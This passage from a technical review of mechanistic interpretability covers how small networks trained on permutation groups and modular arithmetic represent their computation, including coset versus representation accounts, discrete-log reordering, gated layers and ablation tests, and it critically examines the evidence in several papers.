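The neurons' Fourier spectra are sparser than coset structure requires. For example, the even permutations that leave 5 in place form a subgroup with ten cosets, and the function that marks this subgroup has 44% of its power in each of two representations and 11% in a third. But trained neurons that used such subgroups concentrated on a single representation, and Stander and colleagues had no explanation for this.

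### Interventions that did not separate the accounts

Stander and colleagues changed the trained S₅ networks in ways that the coset account predicts should either break or preserve them. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, later made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups apart from itself and the one containing only 0, so its networks cannot use exact cosets. These are averages over 128 networks for each task:

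| Change | S₅ accuracy | S₅ loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
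| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

Stander and colleagues gave particular weight to the absolute value result. In their account, a single ReLU neuron is a noisy test for a coset because it outputs zero for every negative total, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value makes the test complete. This change reduced the loss by a factor of several million, an improvement they argued the matrix account does not predict.

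But the loss also fell for addition modulo 53. Wu and colleagues explain this by splitting ReLU(x) into x/2 + |x|/2, as before. Because the x/2 parts cancel in the logits, replacing ReLU with |x| approximately doubles the logits. When accuracy is already near perfect, this makes the network more confident in its right answers and roughly squares a small loss. Squaring the original loss of 0.071 gives 0.005, close to the measured 0.0045. Reversing both signs is harmless because |x| does not change and the x/2 parts cancel anyway.

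Swapping the embeddings is just as uninformative. Multiplication in S₅ depends on order, so the swap should break any algorithm for it. The swap also breaks the networks for addition modulo 53, where order is irrelevant, because the two embeddings are trained separately and do not match. The interventions could have refuted the coset account and did not, but networks without cosets gave the same results.

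The output weights provide better evidence. Stander and colleagues found that neurons testing for the same coset had output weights with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons whose subgroups differ only by a relabelling of the objects, such as H₁ and H₂, the average was −0.002, although such neurons often share a representation. The coset that a neuron tests for therefore determines which answers it makes more likely, and we would miss this if we knew only its representation.

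### The unified account

Wu and colleagues found that each earlier account left out part of the structure. The matrix account does not specify how ReLU contributes. The coset account puts few constraints on the output weights and does not specify which values a neuron should assign to the cosets. Those values matter because a network will do badly if the two inputs nearly cancel for many wrong combinations.

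They fill these gaps with what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange among themselves. For the triangle representation of S₃, the three corners form such a set. For the standard representation of S₅, the smallest has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, u₁ to u₅. Each neuron uses a pair (uᵢ, uⱼ) from the set, and all neurons in the circuit share one more vector, v. Up to scaling, a neuron's weights are

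- from the left permutation: uᵢ · ρ(a)v
- from the right permutation: −v · ρ(b)uⱼ
- to candidate answer c: −uᵢ · ρ(c)uⱼ.

The first weight is a weighted sum of entries of ρ(a), so its spectrum contains only one representation. Since ρ(a) only rearranges the five vectors, the weight also equals tₖ = uₖ · v, where k = a(i), so it is constant on cosets. The H₁/H₅ neuron has i = 1, j = 5 and the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for t₁ to t₅. Wu and colleagues prove that a function has this form if and only if it is constant on cosets and its spectrum contains only one representation.

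The full circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs. We can follow how it picks the answer. A neuron with the pair (uᵢ, uⱼ) lowers the logits of candidates with c(i) = j relative to all others. Only five pairs therefore count against any one candidate, and apart from a constant its score is

score(c) = −Σ max(0, t at a(i) − t at the position of c(i) in b), with i running from 1 to 5.

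For the right answer, c(i) = b(a(i)), so the position of c(i) in b is a(i) and every term is zero. For a wrong answer, the subtraction pairs the five t values with the same values in a different order. If the values are all different, at least one difference is positive, so the score is below zero. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the best wrong candidate scores 2 below the right one for every pair of inputs. This even margin depends on all neurons sharing the same v, a condition missing from both earlier accounts.

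The account also explains an observation that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S₅ has two irreducible representations with 4 × 4 matrices, the standard one and another that multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. Their networks learned the standard one much more often. Its smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, while the other's smallest ρ-set has 10 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100.

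### What Wu and colleagues could verify

Wu and colleagues tested the account by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. For each network, a program builds an idealised version that follows the account exactly and calculates the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. It then computes an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this limit for a pair of inputs, the real network must answer that pair correctly. An incomplete explanation gives a weak bound because the program must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

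The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, and took about a third of the time needed to check all the inputs directly. Most networks got a bound near either 100% or 0%, and the average was 50.4%. A similar program based on the coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network.

The bound of zero is only weak evidence against the coset account, although a high bound would have been strong evidence for it. Wu and colleagues note that turning an informal explanation into a bound involves choices, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

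Many of the networks with poor bounds visibly depart from the unified account. In some, the neurons do not have the same v, and these networks tend to have higher losses and larger weights. In others, some of the required pairs are missing. These two groups make up 45% of the S₅ networks. Wu and colleagues found the same problems in 48% of networks trained on S₄ and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five objects. They do not know how such networks reach high accuracy.

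### Whether the dispute is settled

Later papers mostly treat the dispute as resolved. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the two formalisms as unified, and *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) says Wu and colleagues reconciled them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents the representation algorithm as an empirical finding about trained networks.

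Experiments by Jeong and colleagues also suggest that the two descriptions share an embedding space. They trained S₅ networks whose embeddings and output weights could use only a chosen set of dimensions. With the 16 dimensions of the standard representation, the networks reached 95% test accuracy after a median of 150 steps, compared with 64,050 for unrestricted networks. Networks limited to a five-dimensional basis taken from the coset account reached only 1.7% accuracy on both training and test pairs, but extending the basis to 17 dimensions raised accuracy to 100%.

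The failure of the small basis is not evidence against the coset account, because that account requires neurons for many related subgroups, and five dimensions can represent the cosets of only one subgroup like H₁. The 25 tests of the form "position i contains j" span 17 dimensions, the 16 of the standard representation plus a constant.

For individual neurons, the dispute is largely settled. In all the S₅ networks that Wu and colleagues examined, the neurons had both sparse spectra and inputs that were constant on cosets, and these two properties together determine the form of the input weights. It is less clear why training produces both. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that squaring neurons trained on the whole multiplication table each converge to a single representation, with coefficient matrices of rank one. The neurons in the unified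 account have this form, but a rank-one coefficient matrix does not by itself make a function constant on cosets.

The unified account gives a verified explanation of the whole network in nearly half of the S₅ cases. In these cases, the matrix and coset accounts are both incomplete descriptions of the same circuit. In the networks with missing pairs or no shared v, the individual neurons still look as expected, but nobody has yet explained how their contributions combine.

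## When single-neuron spectra miss the structure

Individual neurons can look disordered even when the network computes with only a few frequencies. The analyst may have listed the inputs in an order that makes a wave look like noise, or the network may mix its waves across neurons, so that each neuron contains several. Reordering the inputs can solve the first problem but not the second.

### Multiplication and the order of the inputs

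Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on various operations modulo 97. For addition, the embedding had a few strong frequencies, as in the standard model. For multiplication, both the embedding and the matrix that turns activations into logits had all frequencies at about the same strength, with cosines stronger than sines. They concluded that multiplication uses every frequency.

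Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that this is an artefact of listing the residues in their ordinary order. A primitive root modulo a prime p is a number g whose powers run through every nonzero residue before repeating. The discrete logarithm of a nonzero residue a is the exponent k for which g^k ≡ a (mod p), with k taken modulo p − 1. Multiplying two nonzero residues adds their logarithms modulo p − 1.

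For p = 7, we can use 3 as the primitive root:

| Logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residue | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Cosine of frequency 1 in the logarithm | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The logarithms of 4 and 5 add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, so the product is 6. This is correct because 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

In the order of the table, the cosine is one smooth cycle. In the ordinary order from 1 to 6, the same values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1. Taking the ordinary Fourier transform modulo 7, with the value at 0 set to zero, divides the variance as follows:

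| Ordinary frequency | Cosine in the logarithm | Sine in the logarithm | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| 2 | 24% | 42% | 33% |
| 3 | 66% | 1% | 33% |

The last column is flat for every prime, not just 7. A classical result in number theory, on Gauss sums, implies that an equally strong sine and cosine in the logarithm together contain every ordinary frequency in equal amounts. An embedding that holds both therefore has a flat ordinary spectrum, even if it uses only one frequency in the logarithm.

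The bias towards cosines also has a simple explanation. Replacing a with p − a adds (p − 1)/2 to its logarithm, which leaves waves of even frequency unchanged and reverses the sign of waves of odd frequency. In the ordinary order, even-frequency waves therefore contain only cosines, and odd-frequency waves only sines. A network that relied mostly on even frequencies would show the bias that Furuta and colleagues saw. Their inputs also included 0, and a network with an unusual embedding for 0 would show the same bias, because a spike at 0 contains equal cosines of every frequency and no sines.

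Nguyen trained the standard model on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out 0, and analysed it in both orders:

| | Ordinary order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies in the embedding | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Average share of a neuron's activation map at its strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Neurons with a share above 85% | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 (96.9%) |

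The key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56.

The task fixes the order before anyone looks at the network, so there is little reason to worry that an analyst chose it to make the list look smooth, which is possible with almost any list. Using a different primitive root only renumbers the frequencies. Nguyen's ordinary transform uses a period of 112 instead of 113, which slightly blurs waves modulo 113. But by the result on Gauss sums, the correct period would not have made the spectrum sparse.

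In follow-up experiments, Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. With the modulus fixed at 113, about 80% of random seeds produced the same mechanism. What the other networks learned is an open question.

Nguyen reports no interventions, but an earlier experiment by Furuta and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They took a network trained on one operation, froze everything except the embedding and the final output matrix, and trained it on another operation. This sped up learning from addition to multiplication and from multiplication to addition, while freezing only the embedding hindered learning in both directions. These results fit the idea that the later layers combine waves in the same way for both tasks, while each task needs its own lookup table. The evidence is only suggestive, because frozen subtraction networks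 failed to relearn even subtraction.

Nguyen interprets diagonal stripes in the reordered activation maps as a sign of the clock algorithm. The count of 496 neurons is not evidence for the clock over the pizza algorithm, because only the pizza neuron, of the two idealised neurons compared earlier, passes the 85% cutoff.

Unlike addition modulo 113, multiplication modulo 113 also has exact cosets, because the group of nonzero residues has 112 elements and 112 is not prime. A wave of frequency 56 takes one value when the logarithm is even and another when it is odd, so it separates squares modulo 113 from non-squares. A wave of frequency 8 repeats every 14 steps, so it gives the same value to all eight residues whose logarithms differ by multiples of 14.

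### Numbers without an inverse

Logarithms of this kind exist only for numbers that have a multiplicative inverse. Modulo 15, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12, so multiplying by 3 cannot be undone. Chen, Hasan and colleagues studied this problem in *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), using a transformer trained on the full multiplication table modulo 165, where only 80 of the 165 residues have inverses.

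They first sort the residues by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. If the modulus has no repeated prime factor, each class is a group under multiplication with its own identity element. Modulo 15, for example, the class with greatest common divisor 3 contains 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged, so 6 is the identity. The successive powers of 3 are 3, 9, 12 and 6, so these residues have logarithms 1, 2, 3 and 0 respectively.

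We can then multiply 9 by 12 modulo 15 by adding their exponents as powers of 3. The exponents are 2 and 3, which add to 5, or 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 3. A number outside the class has to be multiplied by the identity, 6, first. Both 4 × 6 and 14 × 6 equal 9 modulo 15, so 4 and 14 give the same result when multiplied by 3.

Some classes need several logarithms. The 80 invertible residues modulo 165 form a 2 × 4 × 10 grid, and the Fourier transform runs along all three axes. Chen and colleagues found that a few frequencies held most of the embedding's variance in each class. The last column gives the share that the same number of frequencies would hold if all were equally strong:

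| Greatest common divisor with 165 | Residues in class | Frequencies kept | Share of variance | Share if all were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 18% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 26% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 44% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 57% |

The evidence for sparsity is strong in the large classes but weaker in the small ones, where a few frequencies are about half of all the frequencies.

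In the ordinary order, the same embedding shows some periodic bands that could mislead an analyst. A neuron that responds mainly to multiples of 3 will have a peak at frequency 55, because multiples of 3 recur every three steps and 165/3 = 55. The ordinary spectrum would then show which class the neuron prefers but hide any wave inside that class.

Chen and colleagues' evidence about neurons consists of heat maps. After reordering, these show blocks that match the classes, with periodic patterns inside the blocks. Waves within each class explain between 71% and 99% of the variance in the output logits. The highest figure is for answers in a class with only two members, which is easy to fit. The lowest is for the 80 invertible residues, so a good part of that computation remains unexplained. They describe all their evidence as correlational.

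### Polynomials with no clear pattern

Some other operations become addition or multiplication when the residues are relabelled. Furuta and colleagues found that ab + a + b produces a dense spectrum like that of multiplication, and they note that it equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. Following Nguyen's method, one might sort the residues by the discrete logarithm of a + 1. For a² + b², the embedding was weighted toward cosines, which makes sense because a and p − a have the same square and should get the same embedding. The output weights were sparse, as they are for addition.

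Furuta and colleagues found no clear pattern for a² + ab + b². The network failed to generalise when trained on 30% of the pairs, and needed at least 80% to do so. They class this polynomial as non-factorisable, meaning it cannot be built from powers of a + b or a − b. Modulo 97 it does factor, into (a − 35b)(a − 61b), but each factor contains both numbers. An embedding handles a and b separately, so it cannot relabel the inputs as these factors. The lack of a pattern is more likely to mean that there was no general solution to find than that the analyst used the wrong order.

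One network may also need several orders at once. When Furuta and colleagues trained a network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, its embedding had a few tall peaks, as in addition, and cosines at every frequency, as in multiplication.

### Two waves shared by two neurons

Even with the inputs in the right order, a neuron's spectrum can be mixed. Let s = a + b, and suppose that two neurons carry two equally strong waves:

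neuron 1 = (cos w₁s + cos w₂s)/√2

neuron 2 = (cos w₁s − cos w₂s)/√2

(ReLU neurons would also need a constant to keep their activations positive.) Each neuron has half of its variance at each frequency, so each has a Fourier concentration of 0.5. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees separates the waves:

(neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2 = cos w₁s

(neuron 1 − neuron 2)/√2 = cos w₂s

Both combinations score 1.0. The output weights can form these combinations just as easily, so storing the waves this way doesn't hurt the network's performance. If twelve waves were mixed equally over twelve neurons, each neuron would score 1/12, or about 0.08, which is the chance level for noise.

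Principal component analysis cannot find this rotation. The two neurons are uncorrelated and each has a variance of ½, so every direction in the plane has the same variance. The analysis will therefore return an arbitrary pair of axes, which would score 0.82 on average. If one wave were clearly stronger than the other, the principal components would be the two pure waves, but when the strengths are close, noise can determine the axes.

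An analyst could instead search for the direction with the highest Fourier concentration, but this search can find a perfect wave even in pure noise. For p = 113, averaging a neuron's activations over the inputs with each sum gives a vector of 113 values, which lies in a 112-dimensional space once we subtract its mean. If these vectors are linearly independent for 112 neurons, we can reproduce any wave exactly with a weighted sum of them.

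### Gated layers

Many modern language models use gated linear units (GLUs) in place of ordinary MLP layers. A GLU computes two projections of its input x, applies a nonlinear function σ to one of them, and multiplies the two element by element:

activations = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x).

Smithline and Mascioli compared GLUs with ordinary, or dense, MLPs in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They gave the GLU 340 neurons and the dense layer 512, so that both had about 131,000 parameters, and trained five random seeds of each. They grouped activations by the sum and measured Fourier concentration, both for single neurons and for principal components:

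| | Dense | GLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average neuron | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Top principal component | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Average of the top six components | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Variance in the top ten components | 85.8% | 100.0% |

They conclude that gating rotates the Fourier structure out of the neuron basis and into a small subspace. The results show that single neurons understate the structure in a GLU, but they are weaker evidence for a rotation that principal components can undo.

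A concentration score of 0.49 is far below the 1.0 of a separated wave. If a layer contains five equally strong frequencies, even a random combination of its neurons has an expected score of about 0.46. The principal components may therefore show only that the layer contains few frequencies, not that each component has isolated one.

The single-neuron average may also be low because it gives every neuron equal weight, including any that are nearly inactive and whose activations are mostly noise, while principal components depend mainly on the most active neurons. Smithline and Mascioli found that the GLU's weights shrank to about a fifth of their size during training, so some neurons could plausibly be nearly inactive. Weighting the average by each neuron's variance would help distinguish the two explanations.

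Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The main results give the GLU's average as 0.17, about twice the chance level, but a later comparison gives 0.07 for what should be the same networks. A GLU trained on a different task, adding 7 to three-digit numbers, also scored 0.07, so the figure may have been copied from there. The dense average is also questionable, because one seed scored 0.09 while the other four averaged about 0.40. Only three of the five dense networks grokked within the training time, and their average accuracy across all five was 66.8%, although the main figure's caption gives about 100%. If the dense average includes networks that never grokked, it understates how periodic a grokked dense layer is, and the true gap between dense and GLU layers is larger.

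With five seeds each, the difference between 0.34 and 0.17 is only about twice its standard error. Smithline and Mascioli's comparison of mixture-of-experts layers, which send each input to one of four smaller MLPs, is more convincing. Neurons averaged 0.48 with ordinary experts and 0.16 with gated ones, and the results for ordinary experts hardly varied between seeds.

To find out where the concentration drops, they measured the parts of one GLU separately. The gate scored 0.360 and the other projection 0.371, but their product scored only 0.220. (The dense network with the same seed scored 0.443.) Multiplication can lower the score without any rotation, because it creates new frequencies:

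cos w₁s · cos w₂s = ½ cos((w₁ + w₂)s) + ½ cos((w₁ − w₂)s).

Both inputs here score 1.0, while the product scores 0.5. A rotation only redistributes waves that are already in the layer.

The score of 0.371 is also hard to interpret. The second projection is a linear function of x, so its average can depend on the sum only if attention varies with the input. Concentration measures how that dependence divides among frequencies, but not its size.

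Smithline and Mascioli also looked for the structure in the weights. They ignored σ, combined the GLU's three weight matrices into one array, and extracted its ten strongest patterns of interaction between a and b. Their concentration averaged 0.38. But the calculation passes each pattern through the embeddings of a and b, which may already contain only a few frequencies. With embeddings that contain seven equally strong frequencies, a random pattern would score about 0.37. The comparison needs a baseline with the same embeddings and random weights.

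### Effects that depend on several neurons

Principal components and rotations deal with weighted sums of neurons, but a network could also respond to a combination of neurons in a way that no weighted sum captures. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) proposes a method for finding such combinations. It uses a Fourier transform over the neurons' on/off patterns rather than over residues.

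They reduce each neuron to xᵢ = 1 if it is on and −1 if it is off. Any function f of n such neurons, such as a logit, can be written as

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · (product of xᵢ for i in S), with S running over all sets of neurons.

The coefficient f̂(S) measures how much the neurons in S contribute jointly to f. Suppose f is 1 when two neurons are both on or both off, and −1 otherwise. Then f = x₁x₂, where xᵢ is 1 if neuron i is on and −1 if it is off. Neither neuron has any effect on average, but together they determine the output.

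A layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² possible sets of neurons, far too many to check individually. The method relies on the squared coefficients having a fixed total. It uses sampling to estimate how much of this total a large family of sets accounts for, discards the family if the amount is small, and otherwise splits it into smaller families. This is efficient only if a few sets account for most of the total.

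To adapt to neural networks, the method also sets f to zero for patterns that never occur in the data and discards sets that duplicate the information in smaller ones. Discarding these sets could cause trouble in a frequency group, where neurons with nearly the same phase switch on and off together. The filter would treat those neurons as redundant even if they all contribute to the logits.

Reing and colleagues' method recovered the correct importance of each variable in an artificial function of four variables, and came close when they added 96 noise variables. They also tested it on RoBERTa, a language model, fine-tuned to classify emotions. Intervening on the sets of neurons it found changed the classification for 32.4% of sentences. In one sentence, changing neuron 700 alone altered the result, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not. A single neuron and its group disagreed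 in this way in only 0.96% of cases, so joint effects made little difference in this test.

The method has not been applied to a grokked network, and it may work poorly on one. In the standard model, each logit is close to a weighted sum of the activations. That sum depends on the size of each activation, which the method discards by reducing each neuron to on or off.

### Directions that are readable but unused

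Activations along a direction can form a clean wave that has no effect on the answer. The standard model's output matrix has 113 rows and 512 columns, so at least 399 dimensions of activation space have no effect on the logits through this matrix. An analyst could still read information from those dimensions.

The spectra of many ReLU neurons are dominated by waves that depend on only one of the input numbers, such as cos wa. An analyst can easily read cos wa from the layer, but the output weights cancel it, so it doesn't affect the model's output.

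Smithline and Mascioli's GLU experiment may contain another example. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers on the activations, which recovered the task information with 100% accuracy from the gate, the other projection and their product. If the probes predicted the sum, it could already be decoded linearly from the MLP's input, x, before any nonlinear step. But when they removed the MLP's output, leaving only the direct path from x to the logits, accuracy fell to 1.4%, just above the chance level of 0.9%. The direct path therefore did not decode the sum from x as a probe could.

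### Subspaces compared across seeds

One response is to look for what different training runs have in common, assuming that accidents of a single run will not recur. Individual neurons are of little use for this because runs differ in the frequencies they use and in which neuron does what. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, extracts a subspace from each network separately and compares the subspaces.

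The extraction uses a matrix H of mean-centered activations for all inputs and a matrix J of the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those activations. A direction matters only if the activations vary along it and the outputs are sensitive to it, so Schiffman takes the singular value decomposition of HJᵀ, which ranks directions by both. The top few directions form a candidate core. The core is sufficient if the network still works with only the core left in the layer, and necessary if removing it drops accuracy to near chance.

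Recurrence across seeds is not enough by itself. Schiffman trained 12 small transformers to predict a random process with four states. The three directions that correlated best between networks were neither sufficient nor necessary, and even random three-dimensional subspaces had a best correlation of 0.89 across networks. The extracted cores were both sufficient and necessary, but in three networks that Schiffman compared closely, they lay at angles of 76 to 89 degrees to one another, so the networks had stored the same information in almost entirely different directions.

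For modular addition, Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers with p = 53. Before grokking, the candidate cores failed both tests, and afterwards they passed. Schiffman then fitted a matrix A that predicts how the core's coordinates z change when the sum increases by 1:

z(s + 1) ≈ A z(s).

A wave of frequency k appears in the core as a sine and a cosine, and adding 1 rotates this pair by angle w = 2πk/p. The matrix A then has eigenvalues cos w ± i sin w, which lie on the unit circle. The fitted eigenvalues moved onto this circle at grokking.

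This fit can separate frequencies with equal variances, which principal components could not, because different frequencies still give A different eigenvalues. Rotating the neuron axes leaves those eigenvalues unchanged. If the two mixed neurons in the earlier example had partners carrying the matching sines, the fit would recover w₁ and w₂ under any rotation.

The inputs still need to be in the right order. "Add 1" assumes that the residues are in their ordinary order, although Schiffman presents the fit as requiring no assumption about the form of the algorithm. For multiplication, the corresponding step would be to multiply by a primitive root.

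The three networks also differed in which frequencies they used and how many. All three used rotations, but that is a much weaker similarity than sharing the same frequencies or neurons. In this task, a type of computation recurs across seeds, but researchers have to work out the details for each network.

The size of the core depends on when and how the analyst measures it. With weight decay left on, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 between grokking and epoch 20,000, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. The number of dimensions needed to keep the network working stayed about the same, but more and more had to be removed to bring it down to chance, because the additional frequencies could take over. Schiffman notes that passing both tests does not make every dimension of a core necessary, and that removing or isolating a subspace can produce activations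 unlike any that normally occur in the network.

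## Interventions on neurons and frequencies

To test whether a network's answers depend on a periodic neuron or a frequency, researchers delete it, delete everything else, or replace it with an idealised version, and then measure performance again.

### Replacing and removing parts of the standard model

Nanda and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on the standard model. They measured the loss, which is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A network that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

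| Change to the network | Loss | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | +3% |
| Keep only each neuron's waves in a + b at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | −77% |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | −70% |
| Project the activations onto ten key directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | −50% |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 | |

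The polynomials are the single-frequency fits described earlier, which can miss up to 15% of a neuron's variance. Replacing the 433 neurons with them left accuracy unchanged and barely affected the loss, so the network makes almost no use of the variance the fits miss. A remainder of that size can matter a great deal in other networks, since those trained on permutations depended on a share of about 11%.

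Keeping only the waves in a + b is a much harsher change, because it deletes every wave that depends on a alone or b alone. These waves make up 74% of the variance in the idealised ReLU neuron. The network performs slightly better without them, which is expected if the output weights cancel them anyway.

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. For the last two tests, Nanda and colleagues took a sine direction and a cosine direction for each key frequency from the output weights. Keeping only these ten of the 512 dimensions halved the loss, and keeping only the other 502 left the network unable to add.

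### What an improvement shows

If the network had a second mechanism, such as memorised answers, deleting everything outside the proposed algorithm should have raised the loss. A fall in loss supports the algorithm more strongly than no change would, because it means the deleted parts behaved like noise and, on balance, pushed the network towards wrong answers.

The percentages make the improvements look larger than they are. When a network is almost certain, raising the right answer's logit by δ relative to the others divides the loss by e^δ, so a 77% fall corresponds to a shift of about 1.5 and a 50% fall to 0.7. These shifts are small beside the lead of about 20 that the right answer needs to reach the original loss against 112 equally likely wrong answers. The network still works after such large deletions, which is stronger evidence than the fall in loss.

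An improvement can also come from the analyst's procedure, because finding a neuron's wave in a + b involves averaging over all 12,769 pairs, which smooths out errors on individual pairs. A replacement can even succeed where the network fails, as it did when Swaroop rebuilt the networks trained on noisy labels. The projection onto ten directions avoids this problem because it treats each pair separately and takes its directions from the network's own weights.

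The loss of 5.27 after removing the ten directions is worse than that of uniform guessing. Random logits with a standard deviation of about 1 would give roughly the same loss, because confident but uninformed predictions increase it, so the result does not imply that the rest of the layer systematically favours wrong answers. The collapse was also predictable from the weights, because the output matrix consists almost entirely of waves at the key frequencies, and removing the matching directions leaves it with almost no usable input.

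### The same tests during training

Nanda and colleagues also removed the key frequencies from the logits throughout training and measured the loss on the training pairs. During memorisation, this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was getting those pairs right without the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the loss without the key frequencies rose while the ordinary training loss stayed flat, so the network was coming to depend on those frequencies for answers it had previously memorised. This shift began well before test accuracy jumped.

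Using the spectra alone would have given a later date, because the Gini coefficients of the embedding and output weights rose sharply only in the cleanup phase, after epoch 9,400.

The reverse test keeps only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. Its loss began to fall before the ordinary test loss, which suggests that the generalising solution was already present alongside the memorised one. Because the reverse test averages over all pairs, it shows that the solution could be recovered from the network's outputs, but not that the network could yet use it to answer new pairs.

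### Removing frequencies one after another

A network that uses several frequencies can often lose one and stay accurate. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* tested this on a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a hidden state of 256 numbers. The network was trained on addition modulo 113 and used six frequencies. Removing any one of them from the output layer left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, but removing them cumulatively did far more damage.

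The last column below offers an explanation by calculating how far the right answer would be ahead of the highest-scoring wrong answer if each remaining frequency contributed a perfect cosine of height 1.

| Frequencies left | Measured accuracy | Lead with ideal cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 15, 20, 29, 54 | 100% | 1.16 |
| 6, 15, 20, 54 | 100% | 0.97 |
| 6, 15, 20 | 87.3% | 0.84 |
| 15, 20 | 28.3% | 0.04 |
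| 20 | 6.2% | 0.002 |
| None | 0.885% | 0 |

With perfect cosines, even one frequency would always give the right answer, because 113 is prime. A real network's logits contain small errors, which determine the output when the correct answer's logit is only slightly higher than the others. The 6.2% accuracy with one frequency is about what choosing at random among the 16 top-ranked answers would give.

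This is compatible with the result for the standard model, where removing any key frequency raised the loss. Loss rises whenever the correct answer's logit lead over the other answers shrinks, but accuracy falls only when another answer's logit exceeds it. Measuring only accuracy could therefore make every frequency appear dispensable.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* adds a random control. The study trained MLPs with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, which has 15 frequencies, and ranked the frequencies by their power in the first layer's input weights. It then kept or removed the strongest ones and compared the results with those for randomly chosen frequencies. These are average test accuracies for five networks trained with the usual learning rule:

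| Number of frequencies | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the strongest | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| Keep random ones | 10% | 21% | 40% | 58% | 76% |
| Remove the strongest | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Remove random ones | 94% | 83% | 62% | 44% | 27% |

The ranking clearly identifies frequencies that matter. But a random set of six includes 2.4 of the strongest six on average, so the random sets are not sets of unused frequencies. They also contain less power than the strongest six, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of removing important frequencies from that of removing a larger part of the weights. Random sets with equal power would be a stricter control.

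The effect of removing frequencies also depends on how the network was trained. The study introduced a learning rule that gives every neuron in the first layer a gradient of the same size. Networks trained this way had 46% accuracy after their six strongest frequencies were removed, compared with 19% under the usual rule. When only those six were kept, accuracy was 69%, compared with 86% under the usual rule. The networks performed the same kind of computation, but it was spread over more frequencies.

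### Why removing one neuron says little

None of the tests on the standard model in the table above removes just one neuron. If the 44 neurons in the group for frequency 14 contribute equally, removing one lowers the height of that wave by 1/44, or about 2.3%. If the five key frequencies also have equal weight, the right answer's total score falls by less than 0.5%, which is very unlikely to change any answer. This small effect would not show that the neuron is irrelevant, because removing all 44 would eliminate the frequency.

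Equal sharing is a reasonable approximation for some networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* found that the neurons in a wide two-layer network had similar magnitudes. *Grokking Can Be Steered* found much less equality under the usual learning rule, where about 84 of the 256 first-layer neurons had output weights below a tenth of the average size.

How many neurons the network can lose depends heavily on how they are chosen. Repeatedly deleting the neuron whose removal lowered test accuracy most brought accuracy below 50% after about 23 deletions. Deleting the neuron whose loss did the least damage on the training pairs instead allowed 191 of the 256 neurons to be removed with accuracy still at 90% or higher.

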